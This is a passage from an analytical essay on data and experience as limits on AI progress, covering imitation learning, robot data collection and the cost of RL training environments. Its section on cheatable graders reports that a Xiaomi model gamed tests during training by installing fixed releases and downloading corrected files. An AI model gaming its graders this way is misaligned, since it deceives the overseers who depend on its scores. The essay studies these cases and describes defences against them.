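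This is compatible with the older result, which holds e fixed. A longer demonstration contains more steps to learn from, so e can fall as T rises. If tasks become ten times longer and e falls tenfold, e·T² grows only tenfold. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without assumptions beyond these conditions, asking the expert for corrections brings no improvement. When they trained systems to copy an expert in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the systems did as well on long runs as on short ones.

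Pretraining a language model meets some of these conditions, because it uses the logarithmic loss and the same parameters for every token. Therefore, the quadratic limit alone is a poor reason to think that models trained on text must fail at long tasks.

But the conditions often fail in practice. Sometimes the learner cannot represent what the expert does, for instance because the expert sees things the learner cannot. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that errors in behaviour cloning grew strongly with the length of the task in simulated movement tasks, and suggested that this mismatch may matter more than having too few samples. The same problem arises in office work, where a person may be acting on a telephone call that the screen recording leaves out.

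Experts also make mistakes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* that if a learner has only recordings of such an expert, the number of demonstrations it needs to match what the expert would achieve without the mistakes grows exponentially with the length of the task. By their formula, errors on 1% of the steps in a 1,000-step task raise that number more than 20,000-fold. If the learner can instead ask the same expert what to do in the situations it reaches itself, the number need not grow with length, provided that the mistakes are fairly rare and the expert would otherwise always act the same way in a given situation. Sriraman and colleagues also trained language models on school mathematics problems with a deliberately noisy teacher, and learning from corrections clearly beat learning from recordings.

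*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when a system learns continuous movements by imitation, its errors can grow exponentially even if the expert it copies is perfect. This result matters mainly for robots.

### The "Era of Experience"

These results all measure how closely a system can match an expert. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on Go, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argue that matching people is no longer enough. They believe developers have used up most of the human data that could improve a strong system, or soon will. In their view, that data doesn't contain new theorems and technologies, and a system will quickly outgrow any fixed procedure for generating synthetic data. Experience, however, becomes more useful as the learner improves, because a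 better learner attempts harder things.

Their main evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for proving theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated another 100 million by interacting with a program that checks every step. It became the first program to perform at medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton also want different rewards. Today, an expert often judges a model's answer before anyone has acted on it, so the model cannot learn a strategy that the expert would underrate. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of acting on the answer. If a model suggests a cake recipe, the score should come from someone who eats the cake rather than an expert who reads the recipe. A health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep over many months. They expect no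 shortage of such signals, and list profit, exam results and energy consumption among many others.

I think this confuses the number of things one can measure with the number of attempts one can score. One of their examples is a science agent that is rewarded when carbon dioxide levels fall. The measurement is easy, but there is only one atmosphere and it takes years to respond. Another is an agent that looks for stronger materials and is scored by a simulator that could run continuously. AlphaProof resembles the second case, so we can learn little about the first from its success.

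Silver and Sutton acknowledge much of this. They write that agents trained by self-play in games never progressed from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended ones. They also expect the time needed for physical experience, such as drug trials, to act as a "natural brake" on self-improving AI. Their essay therefore supports the view that experience is a separate constraint, although they are confident that AI developers will overcome it.

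Human data also still has advantages. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, reports that learning from human demonstrations has solved tasks that the reinforcement learning methods in the same comparison could not. AlphaProof itself needed human proofs to start from. Ineffable Intelligence, Silver's new company, is testing a more radical approach than the essay's, with no pretraining and no human data, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Sequoia is an investor describing a plan, so its account is not evidence that the approach works.

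Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to the essay in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful future systems will be more like MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play games, than like today's language models, but he strongly disagrees that researchers already know, even in outline, how to make such systems follow instructions or care about people. Silver and Sutton propose adjusting the reward with user feedback, so that a little human data guides a lot of independent learning. If Byrnes is right, a good reward may be much harder to provide than they suggest, and without one a system does not learn from experience what people want from it.

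### Slow feedback on long work

Anyone can read published papers and company reports, but few people see the steps that produced them. A paper describes the experiment that worked but seldom mentions the designs the researchers abandoned or why they tried the next one. Researchers spend much of their day making such choices, and a system that learns only from papers gets little data on them.

A system could work out the steps itself by trying and being scored, but a month-long project gives only one score a month. A developer can run 10,000 copies at once and collect 10,000 scores. But if each new version has to learn from the last version's completed projects, there can be at most twelve rounds of learning a year. Each copy also needs its own project, and for many kinds of work there are not 10,000 clients or laboratories willing to provide one.

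Faster computers do not shorten the time spent waiting for experiments or for other people to reply. Suppose a project takes a person 160 hours, 40 of which are spent waiting. A system that works 100 times as fast could do the other 120 hours of work in a little over an hour, but the project would still take about 41 hours, roughly a quarter of the original time. Making the system another 100 times faster would save only about one more hour.

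Rewards are also sparse. Forethought notes that reinforcement learning systems now take hundreds or thousands of steps before they receive one, and thinks that scoring the intermediate steps could bring a large one-time gain in data. But someone would then have to judge each step before seeing its results, a practice that Silver and Sutton criticise. Like the early rewards that Cotra described, this scoring works best where experts can recognise good work immediately.

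### Recording experts and learning from customers

AI companies are now paying for the missing steps. Through Project Mercury, OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Mercor, a marketplace that hires credentialed experts for such work, had reportedly reached gross revenue of about $2 billion a year by mid-2026. Forethought, which collected these figures, warns that such firms' revenue overstates what AI companies spend on experts, because it includes the platforms' margins, less skilled work and sales to other customers.

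Forethought's proposal to record 1,000 people in each job for four months would require about 670,000 working hours per job. At the bankers' rate of $150 an hour, that would cost about $100 million. People who record their ordinary work would probably charge much less, since their employers already pay them. The price is therefore manageable for jobs that employ many people, but not for every specialised role.

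These recordings show the steps of the work, which is a real improvement over finished spreadsheets. But however many hours they contain, they include the workers' mistakes and leave out information that never appeared on the screen, and copying from recordings works worst under those two conditions. Forethought is less worried about messy recordings because people also learn from messy examples, but it assumes a learning algorithm much better than today's.

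A developer can go further and pay experts to correct the system's own attempts, as in DAgger. If an expert needs ten seconds for each step of a 1,000-step task, one review takes a little under three hours and costs about $400. A thousand reviews, very roughly the number required in theory for a task this long, would cost about $400,000, which is little for a valuable kind of work. This is probably the best answer to the shortage for tasks in which an expert can immediately see the right step. It doesn't help when the expert also has to wait for the outcome to know which step was right.

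Systems already in use could supply the rest, since customers give them real tasks with real consequences. But the companies with the most useful data are reluctant to share it. Forethought observes that AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. A firm that shared its specialised knowledge would help its competitors, who could use the same AI.

Forethought expects firms to eventually agree to sell their data, because the data would be worth more to an AI company than to the firm that owns it, and because a contract can reserve the resulting model for that firm. But it also gives a reason why they might not. Suppose three firms in an industry earn $1 each. If all three sold their data, the industry's profit would rise to $9. If only two sold, it would rise to $5, and the third firm would collect $4 of that because its knowledge would be scarce.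 An equal split of the $9 gives each firm only $3, so each has a reason to hold out, and the deal may collapse.

Even with permission, a developer sees only part of what happens. A chat service can record that a user accepted a business plan, but usually not whether the business made money. Silver and Sutton say that current systems carry little or nothing from one conversation to the next, so they cannot adapt to a particular user over months. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab, a company that aims to build systems that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

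AI research is the main exception to these difficulties. Forethought points out that AI companies have complete access to the place where this work happens, and can study in detail where their systems go wrong. They don't need to persuade another firm to share anything. Of all kinds of research, AI research is probably the most likely to have plentiful experience to learn from.

### Whether compute can replace experience

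Some AI researchers reply that in reinforcement learning, compute is data, because a system can always produce more experience by running more attempts. This is true for Go, where each game needs only the compute to choose the moves. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the learner and so is always about the right strength, and nobody has to design harder tasks as the learner improves. Twice the compute therefore produces twice as many useful games. Silver and Sutton report that AlphaZero, which extended this method to chess, improved with larger networks, more games and longer thinking, and found strategies that changed how people play.

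Formal mathematics and much of programming come close to this, but most office work involves other people, whom a developer cannot copy. A language model can play the part of a client, and with enough compute the developer can generate as many conversations as they want. But the system learns what satisfies the language model, and where that model differs from real clients, further practice may make the system worse at the real job. Silver and Sutton suggest a more flexible version, in which a system learns a "world model" that predicts the consequences of its actions, uses it to plan, and keeps correcting it with real observations. The system then learns more from each observation and needs less real experience, but the corrections still have to come from the world.

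Machine learning research falls between Go and office work. Its experiments run on computers, so the results are real and a developer can get more of them by using more compute, but each experiment takes a lot of it. Patel and Han's largest experiments comparing old and new training data took 10¹⁹ FLOP each. A million research attempts with one such experiment each would take 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A million attempts is still only a fifth of the number of games that AlphaGo Zero played.

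Running a business is at the other extreme. With twice the compute, a system can write twice as many plans for a company's next quarter, but the company can carry out only one of them, and nobody knows how well it worked until the quarter is over.

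## Physical experience and robots

A robot that handles objects has to learn from records of movement and touch, and very few exist. People have written trillions of words, but nobody had a reason to record the angle of every joint in an arm while it folded a towel. *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025), an editorial in *Science Robotics*, estimated the size of this gap. Ken Goldberg is a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which builds machines that sort parcels.

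### Rebuilding the 100,000 years

Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years is the time a person would need to read or view the material used to train large models. The editorial counts text and images, but in a Robot Report interview, *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he said that he had counted only text. For text alone, someone who reads four words a second without stopping would read about 126 million words a year, or about 1.3 × 10¹³ words in 100,000 years. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than the 15 trillion used to train Llama 3.

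The largest dataset of remotely operated robots that Goldberg knew of held about one year of data. *PRIME-1*, by Satish, Mahler and Goldberg, reports that machines from Goldberg's own company, Ambi, had recorded over 200,000 hours of sorting real parcels by January 2025, or about 23 years. A person would still need about 4,400 times as long to read the text used to train a large language model.

The size of the gap between text and robot data depends on how one compares an hour of reading with an hour of grasping. Satish and colleagues count each patch of 16 by 16 pixels in an image as a token, and their machines had taken well over a billion images. If each image measured 640 by 480 pixels, it would contain 1,200 patches, and the collection would hold over a trillion tokens. The gap would then be about 14-fold instead of 4,400-fold. Counting patches overstates the robots' experience, because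 pictures of piles of parcels look much alike.

*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a post on the robotics blog It Can Think, assumes a much lower conversion rate of one useful token per camera frame, at ten frames a second. A robot working day and night would then need about 6,300 years to collect 2 trillion tokens, the size of the training set for the language model Llama 2. The post multiplies this by ten because no robot collects useful data every second, and rounds the result up to 70,000 years.

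Goldberg's comparison also assumes that a robot needs as much experience as a language model, which nobody has shown. He told The Robot Report that robots will need more, because physical tasks are more complex. But a robot can start from a model that has already learned from text and pictures what a towel is, and then only has to learn the movements.

The waiting time is the weakest part of the argument because Goldberg assumes that developers will keep collecting about one year of data per year. A hundred thousand years is 876 million hours, which a million people could record in about five months of ordinary working time. That would close the gap only if robots can learn from recordings of people.

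### Remote operation and recordings of people

In teleoperation, a person steers a robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the position of every motor. Developers then train a model to predict the operator's next movement, so the method has the weaknesses of copying an expert. Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot*, a 2026 survey of the field, says the method's main strength is that the data contains only movements the robot can make.

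Every hour of such data takes an hour of both a person's and a robot's time. Operators often cannot feel what the robot is touching, which makes delicate work hard to demonstrate. Developers use only a fraction of what they record. In *Take Ten-Thousand*, Chen's report on the industry in China, a Beijing researcher said that operators often suffered fatigue and joint pain after hours of slow, repetitive motions. China nevertheless reportedly had 40 state-owned centres for collecting robot data by the end of 2025.

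Video of people at work is far more plentiful. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking, folding laundry and handling things. But software cannot yet recover a finger's exact three-dimensional path from two-dimensional video, and he does not expect a solution in the foreseeable future.

Developers have since worked around part of this problem by recording workers who wear head-mounted cameras and, often, sensors that track their hands. In May 2026, a startup called Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free so that it could sell footage from its cleaners' caps, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*. O’Shei (2026), in *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data*, notes that such footage still lacks the forces at the joints, the sense of touch, and the limits of any particular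 robot's wrist or gripper.

The table compares the largest collections with some of the open ones. According to Understanding AI, ABC-130K is the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks, although Satish and colleagues had listed an earlier collection, Open X-Embodiment, at 4,000 hours. Paxton (2026) introduces the open collection from the company Lightwheel in *Ep#102*. Maniformer, a Shanghai startup, built its collection with wearable recorders and has delivered more than 20,000 of the recorders, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's Maniformer Surpasses 1 Million Hours of Physical AI Data*. The Ambi figure is a later count by Ambi Robotics.

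| Collection | Who is doing the task | Hours | Equivalent in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-130K (open) | Robots | 3,500 | 0.4 |
| Physical Intelligence, for its first model | Robots | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| Lightwheel, EgoSuite-Open100K (open) | People | 100,000 | 11 |
| Ambi Robotics | Parcel-sorting robots | over 250,000 | 29 |
| Generalist, for its GEN-1 model | People | over 500,000 | 57 |
| Nvidia, Human-1M (100,000 hours open) | People | 1 million | 114 |
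| Maniformer | People | over 1 million | 114 |

The largest collections equal about a thousandth of Goldberg's 100,000 years, but they are growing quickly. Generalist, a robotics company, had 270,000 hours in November 2025 and over half a million five months later. Maniformer's chief executive expects to eventually reach 100 million hours, which would be about a ninth of Goldberg's figure.

### From hours of data to skill

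Zheng, Niu and colleagues (*EgoScale*, 2026) tested whether recordings of people improve robots' performance. They used a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and produces movements. They pretrained versions of it on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person video, trained each version further on a small number of robot demonstrations, and tested it on a real robot with two hands, each with 22 joints. The tasks included sorting cards and transferring liquid with a syringe.

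The model's error in predicting people's hand movements fell by nearly the same amount each time the data doubled. The average share of a task that the robot completed also rose with every increase in data, starting from 0.30 at 1,000 hours. This is good evidence that human recordings transfer to robots, although the team tested each trained model only 10 to 16 times per task.

With a constant gain per doubling, each improvement also takes as many hours as all the earlier ones together. Going from 20,000 hours to 876 million would take more than 15 doublings, and the experiment covered just over four. The line cannot continue forever, because the error would eventually fall below zero.

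Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* fits a curve without this problem:

L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

L is the error in predicting the next movement on a new task, D is the number of recorded movement sequences used in pretraining, and D_c and α are fitted constants. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error by the same fraction, so the error approaches zero without reaching it. Generalist also found that data quality and diversity mattered more than volume. Its smallest model, with a billion parameters, stopped benefiting from more data, while larger ones kept improving.

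The company then reduced how much robot data each new task needs. Generalist's *GEN-1* reports that the base model learned entirely from people wearing recording devices, and that about one hour of robot data per task was enough to adapt it. Success averaged 99% on several simple tasks, such as folding boxes and packing phones, compared with 64% for the previous model and 19% without pretraining. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports 59% success on ten short tasks after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, and 83% after training on five minutes of data per task.

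Generalist tested its own product on tasks it chose, and it concedes that some tasks did not reach 99%. If the results hold up, they considerably weaken Goldberg's comparison, because each task could need only minutes or hours of data from the robot itself, and many people could record the rest at the same time.

Compute may also run short before data does. Satish and colleagues had trained on only about a tenth of Ambi's recordings and gave cost and compute as the reasons. Generalist's system for GEN-0 could process 6.85 years of experience per day of training, so one pass over its 270,000 hours would take four or five days. One pass over 100,000 years of experience would take the same system 40 years, so compute would also be a constraint if a robot really needed that much.

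### Practising in simulated worlds

Simulation lets developers use compute to generate experience, as self-play did in Go. It works well for walking. The robotics company Figure trained a model through millions of attempts on a virtual copy of its humanoid robot, and the model could then make the real robot walk. Understanding AI reports that another company, Skild, trained a model for the equivalent of 1,000 years in simulation, and that the model could then control a four-legged robot even after engineers had sawed its legs in half.

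Handling objects is much harder to simulate because the result depends on friction, slight bending of the material, and exactly where two surfaces meet. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Robots trained in a slightly inaccurate simulation often fail in the real world.

Trial and error also needs an occasional success to learn from. When researchers tried in 2017 to teach a simulated robot hand to hammer a nail, it learned nothing from a reward for success alone. It needed 50 hours of training with extra rewards for intermediate steps, and about six hours with 25 human demonstrations. The demonstrations also gave it a better technique. A small amount of human data can greatly reduce the compute needed, but somebody has to record it for each kind of skill.

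Developers try to bridge the gap between simulation and reality by randomly varying friction, lighting and other conditions in the simulation, so that the real world resembles one more variation. OpenAI used this method to teach a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. Training for this single task took the equivalent of 13,000 years of simulated practice, more than a tenth of Goldberg's 100,000 years.

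The Allen Institute for AI recently used far less simulated time but a great variety of scenes, generating 5,704 hours of demonstrations in 94,200 environments. A model trained on this data could do several tasks with rigid objects on a real robot, such as putting an apple on a plate. The institute did not attempt cloth, rope, food or tight insertions, for which it considers transfer from simulation to real robots an open problem.

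With a learned world model, which Silver and Sutton also suggested, engineers don't have to write the physics by hand. The model predicts what a robot's cameras will see after a given movement, and the robot practises on those predictions. In DayDreamer, a 2022 experiment that Goldberg co-authored, a four-legged robot learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour of real time. It practised inside a world model that the team kept updating with the robot's own measurements.

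Nvidia's DreamGen project (2025) used a video model to generate clips of a robot doing new tasks. The team estimated the movements in these clips and trained a humanoid on them. The robot performed 22 new behaviours, although people had teleoperated it on only one pick-and-place task.

More recent systems combine prediction and action in a single model. Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 50,000 hours of first-person video and then adapted to robots. In a standard simulated test, it succeeded 92% of the time in tidy scenes but only 69% when the test varied the scenes at random. A world model is most likely to be wrong about situations that its training recordings rarely cover.

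### Robots that collect data at work

The remaining source of data is robots already in commercial use, which Goldberg considers the option most likely to work over the next few years. Waymo's robot taxis and Ambi's sorting machines record data all day, and people step in remotely when a machine has a problem. The companies use the data to improve the robots, which lets the robots take on similar tasks.

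Deepak Pathak, Skild's chief executive, told Understanding AI that the difficulty is a chicken-and-egg problem. Robots have to be useful before anyone deploys them, but they probably need a fair amount of data to become useful. Deployed robots also tend to repeat the same tasks. A welding arm that makes the same weld a thousand times a day adds very little new data after the first day, and handling parcels doesn't teach a robot to cook. Satish and colleagues found that such learning can be narrow. When they replaced their own pretraining images with public ones, the error in judging distances rose by 23%.

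It Can Think's post combines several data sources to shorten its estimate of 70,000 years. It assumes that 1,000 robots share the work, and that each year of robot data is paired with ten years of simulation and ten years of human video. Dividing by 1,000, 10 and 10 gives 0.7 years, at a cost of roughly a billion dollars.

The division assumes that simulation and human video teach different things, so that their savings multiply. If both teach a robot where to reach but neither teaches it how hard to squeeze, the savings overlap and the amount of real contact data needed hardly falls. The post acknowledges this risk, and also that a varied set of tasks is very hard to get and would not come from a robot fleet in a single warehouse.

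### Data or engineering

In May 2025 Goldberg moderated a debate at a robotics conference in Atlanta on whether data will solve robotics. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) presents the debate and appeared in the same issue as Goldberg's editorial. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* summarises the arguments.

Daniela Rus of MIT argued that physical models work in controlled settings but that their assumptions fail outside them. She said nobody can derive laundry folding from first principles. Her colleague Russ Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples. As the team added demonstrations of many tasks, the robot began to recover from its own errors, a behavior that programmers previously had to code.

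Aude Billard of EPFL in Lausanne replied that robotics differs from language because real data is scarce, simulations are limited and tasks vary endlessly. She expected scaling without an underlying structure to produce brittle systems. Frank Park of Seoul National University added that the physics of motion and force contains knowledge that data alone does not fully capture. A robot that starts with this knowledge does not have to learn it from experience.

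Billard's point about scarcity has weakened because developers have since collected so much data from wearable devices. Her point about variety still stands, because most of Generalist's 99% results come from a robot repeating one task many times in a row, and each new task still needs some data of its own.

Goldberg accepts that learning from data will win eventually, and disputes only the timing. Until then, he wants to combine it with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, in which separate modules calculate positions, paths and forces with known methods. Robots built this way can do paid work sooner, and so start collecting data earlier.

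In It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a roboticist who used to favour such modular methods now also expects data to prevail, but thinks robots will have to improve through their own practice once human demonstrations reach their limits. The two positions are close. Goldberg told The Robot Report that humanoid surgeons and butlers would not arrive within ten years, and in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026) he expected robotics to advance one application at a time. Progress since then has been fast but fits that description.

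### Whether thinking needs a body

All this would matter for human-level AI in general if a mind had to handle the world to understand it. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticized AI from the 1960s onwards, argued that everyday concepts rest on bodily skill. For example, knowing what a chair is means knowing how to sit on one, which depends on having knees that bend the way ours do and on getting tired. He denied that a list of facts could replace this skill, because one would need further facts to know when each fact applied, and so on endlessly.

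Dreyfus aimed this argument at hand-written programs. The best example was Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down common sense as millions of explicit statements. A neural network doesn't need such a list, so the part of the argument about facts does not apply to it. But Dreyfus also thought that a network would generalise as people do only if it had a body and needs like theirs.

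Lenat answered with the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth and had cerebral palsy, and at sixty she had never used her hands. She could not read Braille, so other people had read to her all her life. Sacks found her fluent, intelligent and exceptionally well informed. Lenat concluded that a person can acquire common sense through words, and therefore that a computer could too.

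Dreyfus replied that Madeleine still had a body with an inside and an outside, that people moved it around in the world, and that she had physical feelings and emotions. He argued that this let her imagine what other people were doing when she heard about it. He is right that her case doesn't show that a mind could do without any bodily experience. But it does show that a person can think well without skilled movement or sight, which are what robot datasets record. Dreyfus's reply relies on the experience of being moved, touched and hungry, which is different from the 100,000 years of data that robot developers lack.

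People who become paralysed as adults are weaker evidence because they keep what they learned before. Young children learn a great deal by looking as well as by using their hands, and Madeleine could do neither.

Lenat and Dreyfus did not have the example of language models, which learn mostly from text and have no body, yet write programs and draft legal arguments. Generalist claims in *GEN-1* that machines can make sense of the knowledge on Wikipedia only by experiencing the physical world, but the company sells robot models and offers no test of the claim.

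*Embodied intelligence in 2026*, a guide for software engineers, cites a University of Southern California preprint that argues intelligence needs grounding, meaning a link between symbols and the things they stand for, but that a body is only one way to get it. A model also gets such a link when a program passes or fails its tests. Text conveys much bodily experience secondhand, because people with bodies wrote it.

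### Physical work and desk work

Training data for physical work is scarce. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it is fairly easy to get a computer to play checkers and very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Goldberg expects plumbers and electricians to be safe from automation for a long time, while form-filling jobs will become more automated. Cheap recordings of people have made the data shortage less severe than he estimated, but they are least informative about force and touch, which the skilled trades depend on.

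Office work requires very little physical experience. It consists mostly of handling documents, messages, figures and programs, and an employee who cannot move their hands can do most of it with the right software. For this work, AI lacks experience with clients and with decisions whose results arrive late, and a robot would not provide that experience.

Scientific work varies in how much physical experience it requires. A mathematician needs no laboratory, but a biologist has to run experiments and may notice from the look of a culture that something has gone wrong. Published papers seldom include such observations. An AI system could still plan the experiments and leave the physical work to technicians or to robots, which already do well at repeating one narrow operation. The system would then not need to learn manual laboratory skills, though the experiments would take as long as before.

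How much the shortage of robot data matters therefore depends on the kind of AI in question. If human-level AI means AI that can do people's intellectual work, the shortage need not delay it much. Cotra's transformative AI has to raise economic growth about tenfold, which is harder to imagine without machines that build, repair and carry things. A system that could design factories but not build them might meet the first definition, but its effect on growth would depend on how many builders its owners could hire.

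## What it costs to build tasks and environments for training

Most desk work happens inside software, so developers can build copies of that software for a model to practise in. They pay to build the environment, including its tasks and graders, and then for the compute the model uses when it attempts the tasks. Comparing the two costs helps show whether a lack of money keeps good environments scarce.

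For a 2026 article in Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain consulted 18 people at AI companies and firms that sell environments. For office work, the environment is often a copy of a program or website. In a copy of Airbnb, for example, the task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates, and the grader checks the answer. One copy can hold hundreds of tasks. For programming, the environment is usually a copy of a repository, the folder that holds a software project's files and the history of their changes. Each copy often has only one task.

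### From a repository to a finished task

In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) turned 3,185 open-source projects into 5,545 programming tasks for Xiaomi's models. Agents (models that can run programs and edit files) did the work at every stage. One task is to make a program skip or include hidden files, depending on a setting.

To make a task like this, an agent searches the project for a feature that users can reach and whose results they can see. It deletes the code for that feature, adjusts the rest so that the project still makes sense, and keeps the original code as a reference solution. Then it writes the instruction, which leaves the method to the learner. For hidden files, the instruction would have to explain what the setting does and what the program should return in each case.

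The grader is a set of tests that the learner never sees. An agent writes them by running the original code on chosen inputs and recording the results. Here, the input might be a folder with one ordinary file and one hidden file, tried with the setting on and off. The agent then removes any test that requires more than the instruction does, such as the exact wording of an error message, because correct solutions would fail it.

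Next, an agent installs the project in a container, a sealed-off software environment that a developer can copy and restart. The agent deletes compiled programs, cached copies and old tests that could give away the missing code. The team then runs the tests in six fresh containers. The tests must fail in the two where the feature is missing and pass in the four where the original code has been restored.

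In the last three checks, models attempt the task. One agent tries to recover the solution from leftover files, and the team rejects the task if it succeeds. Another agent attempts the task honestly four times, while a reviewing agent looks for correct solutions that the tests rejected and wrong ones that they accepted. Finally, a leading model makes several attempts, and the team keeps the task only if some succeed and some fail.

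### Why some attempts have to fail

Ye and colleagues trained their model with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. An attempt scores 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't, and its effect on the model depends on its score minus the group's average. If 8 of 32 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. If all 32 pass or all 32 fail, every difference is zero, and the model learns nothing from the compute used on those attempts.

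Several of the people Barber and Denain consulted therefore wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If a model passes a task 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 48% in 32 attempts, 73% in 64 and 92% in 128. So a harder task takes more compute to learn from, even if it costs no more to build.

A task that the model always fails may become useful once the model improves. But it may also be impossible because of a mistake in the instruction or the tests, so some sellers ask a second expert to solve it without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

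Tasks therefore become less useful for training as models improve. Jerry Wu, the chief executive of Halluminate, which sells environments for financial work, estimates that his company has to double the complexity of its tasks every six to eight months to keep them useful (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). At that rate, they would have to be 8 to 16 times as complex after two years. Wu's estimate is rough, and he counts longer tasks, harder reasoning and more files as complexity. Developers can train successive models on the same web text, but they have to keep replacing their tasks.

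### Graders that a model can cheat

The people Barber and Denain consulted consistently said the most important quality of an environment is resistance to reward hacking, though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task.

*MiMo-V2.6* gives examples from the model's training. When asked to repair a fault in pytest, a program for testing software, the model installed a newer release that already had the fix and read the code. In other cases, it downloaded the corrected file from the project's public page or looked up the discussion of the original repair. The resulting code would pass the tests, so the grader would reward the model for copying.

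Cheating does the most harm on hard tasks, just as a larger share of the answers that pass an imperfect check are wrong when the problems are harder. If a model solves a task honestly in 2% of attempts and by cheating in another 1%, a third of the rewarded attempts reinforce cheating.

Xiaomi's team removed leftover files and later versions of each project, and cut the containers off from outside networks. They then had an agent look for remaining ways to cheat. It found many that the team had never seen in training, and it found more after each round of repairs. The team continued until the agent could no longer cheat in any environment. The agent may still have missed some ways to cheat, so the team also inspects attempts during training and gives a score of zero to any that it confirms as cheating.

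Office tasks are harder to grade because a report or a set of slides has no single right answer. Xiaomi's graders use lists of yes-or-no questions. A program answers the questions about facts, such as a value in a database, and a language model answers the rest. To test a list, the team writes solutions that look right but don't complete the task. They also check that the model has left unrelated files alone.

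### What buyers pay

Barber and Denain report that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. Especially complex software tasks can cost $20,000, but this is rare. A copied website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack, the messaging service. Spread over 200 tasks, the more expensive copy would add $1,500 to the cost of each, and the ordinary website would add $100. Buyers pay four to five times as much for exclusive access to an environment as for shared access.

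In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that OpenAI had bought hundreds of copies of websites. At $20,000 each, these would cost between $4 million and $20 million in total, and OpenAI can use them again for later models. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies selling environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and one to three main customers. They also believe that buyers are acquiring defunct startups for their private code, which the buyers can use to make new tasks.

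The market has grown since then. Shao reports that Scale AI, a large data supplier, said in February 2026 that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved reinforcement learning environments. Halluminate says it has four of the top five American developers of closed models as customers and annualised revenue in the mid-eight figures. If revenue is $50 million, that is more than $5 million for each of its nine employees. This suggests that buyers pay well for good environments, though the revenue figure is the company's own and probably includes money it passes on to outside experts.

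In July, the expert marketplace Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds simulated workplaces for AI agents (Lazarus, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, 2026). Mercor's revenue rose 70% to $614 million in the first half of the year, according to a report in The Information relayed by the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (2026). About 91% came from developers of AI models, and Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors. In November, investors valued the company at $20 billion, twice as much as a year earlier (CNA, *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round*, 2026).

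These figures cover expert work of all kinds, so they don't show how much companies spend on environments alone. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, but it also gives no separate figure for environments.

### How much compute a task uses

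Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated how much a developer spends on compute for each task. They work for Mechanize, which sells environments. They assumed that a model would soon write 500,000 tokens per attempt, at $15 per million tokens, and make 64 attempts at each task. That comes to $480 per task in one training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five runs.

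The $2,400 was a forecast for about a year ahead. In August 2025, attempts at the hardest tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens, which puts the compute for all five runs at $480. Erdil and colleagues argued that it makes no sense to train on a $100 task if the compute costs $2,400, because a poor task wastes the compute. They predicted that within a year AI companies would pay a few thousand dollars per task.

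The $15 is what xAI charged customers for its Grok 4 model. Erdil and colleagues used this price because a developer could sell the compute to customers instead of training with it, but the price includes a profit margin. A lower outside estimate is $10 to $1,000 per task, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 per long attempt. It assumes that many tasks are short and that compute costs developers much less than their customers pay.

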